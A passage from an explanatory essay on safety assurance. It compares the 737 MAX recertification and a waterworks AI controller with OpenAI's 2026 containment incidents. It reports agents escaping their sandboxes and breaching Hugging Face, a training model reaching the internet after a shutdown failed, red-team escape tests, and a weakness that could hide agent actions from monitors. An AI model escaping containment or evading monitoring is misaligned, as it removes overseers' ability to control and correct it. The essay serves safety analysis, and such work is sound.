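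People outside Boeing played a much larger part than they had in the original certification, when the FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing's employees. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. For the return to service, FAA pilots flew the test flights, and a panel that included NASA and US Air Force experts reviewed the design. Canada and the European Union flew their own tests, and pilots from several countries tried out the new training.

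The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines then had to install the software, test the sensors, train their pilots in simulators and fly each aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service. Europe lifted its grounding in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had repeatedly predicted an earlier return. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told him that his timetable was unrealistic and could look like pressure on the agency. Boeing dismissed Muilenburg that month.

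Even a review this long covers only the hazards somebody thought to examine. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The panel was unrelated to MCAS, so the work on flight controls could not have prevented the accident.

### OpenAI's restarts

OpenAI restarted its models several times in 2026, after much shorter interruptions. The worst restart was in July, when OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the damaged software store and resumed its cyber tests. Within days, its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

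OpenAI was more careful afterwards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, so exposure grew in stages.

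OpenAI also set a stopping rule. If monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule is right to make stopping the default when people are unsure. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

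OpenAI then tested its new monitoring system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a good result, but OpenAI had built the system with this attack in mind.

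A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring wasn't designed for this failure but flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. The stopping rule was of little use because the run didn't stop, so the waterworks should test the switch that disconnects the pump as well as the alarm that prompts someone to use it.

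### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this incident and resumed on 1 October. The main change was cutting the models off from the live internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement, an "offline world" where models can practise tasks such as browsing and searching without a connection.

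OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of its own AI agents try to escape. *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the agents worked in copies of the research systems, under extra monitoring, and had the source code, the settings and notes on possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner defences had already failed and that the agent controlled the machine underneath. These advantages make a test much more informative, because a barrier that still holds doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

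The agents found unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and told the software's makers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the tests had revealed no way out that agents "could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

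These tests looked for new failures, as the FAA's did in the simulator. But the repairs were to the model's surroundings, and fixing the configuration error doesn't explain why the model looked for a way out. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training and so has to depend on containment. Depending on containment is reasonable when training an experimental model, but it would be a poor basis for releasing one, because users' computers are connected to the internet.

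The outside check is the weakest part. OpenAI's models tested the barriers around its other models, and a model that found a way through might not report it. METR and Redwood Research had separately examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they announced that they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

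OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. It had a good reason to delay some of the details, because its agents had found a serious flaw in widely used software and the maintainers needed time to release a fix. But it could have announced the date of the restart without mentioning the flaw. Members of Congress and others outside the company had no chance to question the decision before it took effect.

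The company has since shortened the time it needs to stop a model. In November it said its research systems could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly harm can follow. In July the agents took more than a day to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face, but Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute.

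### How many hours without a failure?

At the waterworks, the operators overdose the water about once in 1,000 hours, so the controller should have to show a lower rate. If its true rate is *r* overdoses per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, and smaller at any higher rate. After *n* hours without an overdose, the 95 per cent upper bound on the controller's rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

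To lower that bound to one per 1,000 hours, the controller must run for 3,000 hours without an overdose, which takes about 18 weeks day and night. If one overdose occurs, the test must last about 4,700 hours, by the same formula that gave the bound for the sensor check. That exceeds the AI Act's six-month limit on trials outside the laboratory, so the test would need an extension.

A demanding test also rejects many good controllers. The last two columns show the chance that a controller would pass if its overdose rate were half the operators' rate, and if it were a tenth.

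| Overdoses allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing at half the operators' rate | Chance of passing at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

The shortest test would reject a controller twice as good as the operators nearly four times out of five. A works that can run a longer trial should therefore allow an overdose or two, provided it sets the trial length and the number of overdoses allowed before the trial starts. If it plans for 3,000 hours and extends the test to 4,700 only after seeing an overdose, the chance of passing a controller that is no better than the operators rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6.

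The calculation assumes that overdoses occur independently and at a steady average rate, that the test hours resemble later use, and that somebody counts every failure. On a river, conditions during the test can easily differ from those in later use. If floods take up 5 per cent of a 3,000-hour test, the controller runs for only 150 hours in flood water. Even with no overdoses in those hours, the upper bound on the overdose rate during floods is 3/150, or one every 50 hours. The works can extend the test until it has enough flood hours, or keep dosing by hand during floods.

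During the trial, a good operator will sometimes take over before a bad dose reaches the water. The works should count each such rescue as a failure of the controller. Otherwise, an attentive operator could make a dangerous controller look safe.

### When the count starts again

Suppose the controller has run for 2,800 hours without a failure when the developer improves the filter. The new filter may well be better, but the count has to start again because those hours are evidence about the old one. The count also has to start again if the works connects a different sensor, raises the dose limit or moves the controller to another river.

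Boeing made a mistake of this kind with MCAS. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but a safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the old figure.

A new AI model can also make old evidence about its surroundings outdated. OpenAI describes a model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, in situations where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The earlier models' months without an escape were therefore weak evidence that the sandbox would contain the new one.

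This rule may discourage improvements. A developer with 2,800 clean hours might put off an urgent security patch to avoid losing them. The works can exempt a patch if the controller still produces exactly the same doses and alarms when it replays the whole record, and if nothing changes for the operator. A change that alters even a few doses should restart the count, though the works can often return to an earlier stage of the trial rather than the first.

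Restarting also gives the developer more attempts. Suppose a controller that is no better than the operators has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the developer tests five such versions in succession, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 per cent. Whoever approves the controller needs to know how many versions failed before it, and should ask for a longer test after several attempts.

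### Safety cases

No practical test is long enough to show that a failure is very rare. Regulators expect a fault that would crash an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Regulators therefore rely largely on arguments about the design, backed by tests of its parts.

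A safety case sets out such an argument in full. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. At the waterworks, the main claim might be that, on one treatment line, the controller overdoses the water less often than the operators do. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that a stuck filter can no longer cause an overdose because the second sensor would reveal it. Each claim needs evidence, such as replays, and a list of its assumptions. A reader who notices that dirt could block both sensors can then tell which claim fails.

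Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades, but safety cases don't always work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. The independent adviser had not properly checked their work. People who write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made tend to find the evidence they want.

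The idea reached AI laboratories before the incidents of 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that build products on those models, so it would not have applied to the supplier of an agent that controls pumps.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during its pause. It argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be full safety cases covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex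 in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

A safety case is harder to make for training because the model keeps changing. An argument based on its behavior on the first day may be wrong by the tenth. The case therefore has to rely mostly on containment and monitoring, and to specify which results would stop the run.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would put the company "miles ahead" of present practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. The named reviewers are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Given what happened with the Nimrod, the obvious addition is an outside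 assessor with the time and authority to reject a safety case.

### Do organisations act on what reviews recommend?

A return to service often depends on promised changes, such as adding a second sensor by the spring. Somebody has to check that these changes are made on time. The changes AECL planned for the Therac-25 were not made in time to protect the last patient.

The NTSB numbers each of its recommendations, asks the recipient to reply, usually within 90 days, and assigns a status that anyone can look up. A recommendation stays open while the recipient works on it, and the NTSB marks whether it finds the response acceptable. It can also close a recommendation as "unacceptable action", which leaves a permanent record that the recipient refused or did too little. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days and give reasons if it declines a recommendation.

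Recipients eventually act on most of the NTSB's recommendations, but that can take decades. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that could stop a train if its driver didn't. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The NTSB's success rate measures whether recipients did what the board asked, which is easier to establish than whether doing so prevented accidents.

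Evidence about companies that use AI is much thinner. A survey for IBM in September 2026 covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Market Business News reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and that 40 per cent of those organisations had changed their AI policy or framework in response. IBM sells AI systems and advice on managing them, and nobody audited the answers.

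Some of the other 60 per cent may have repaired the software or retrained staff under a policy that was already adequate. A new policy doesn't show that anything improved, since a company can rewrite a document and leave the faulty agent running with the same permissions. A more useful survey would ask whether the company had tried to reproduce the failure after the repair, and whether the failure had happened again.

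The waterworks can keep a short public list of recommendations in the NTSB's style, with an owner, a deadline and a required test for each. Someone other than the engineer who made a repair should mark it finished. If the second sensor is three months late, the controller should stay at its current stage until the sensor has been installed and tested.
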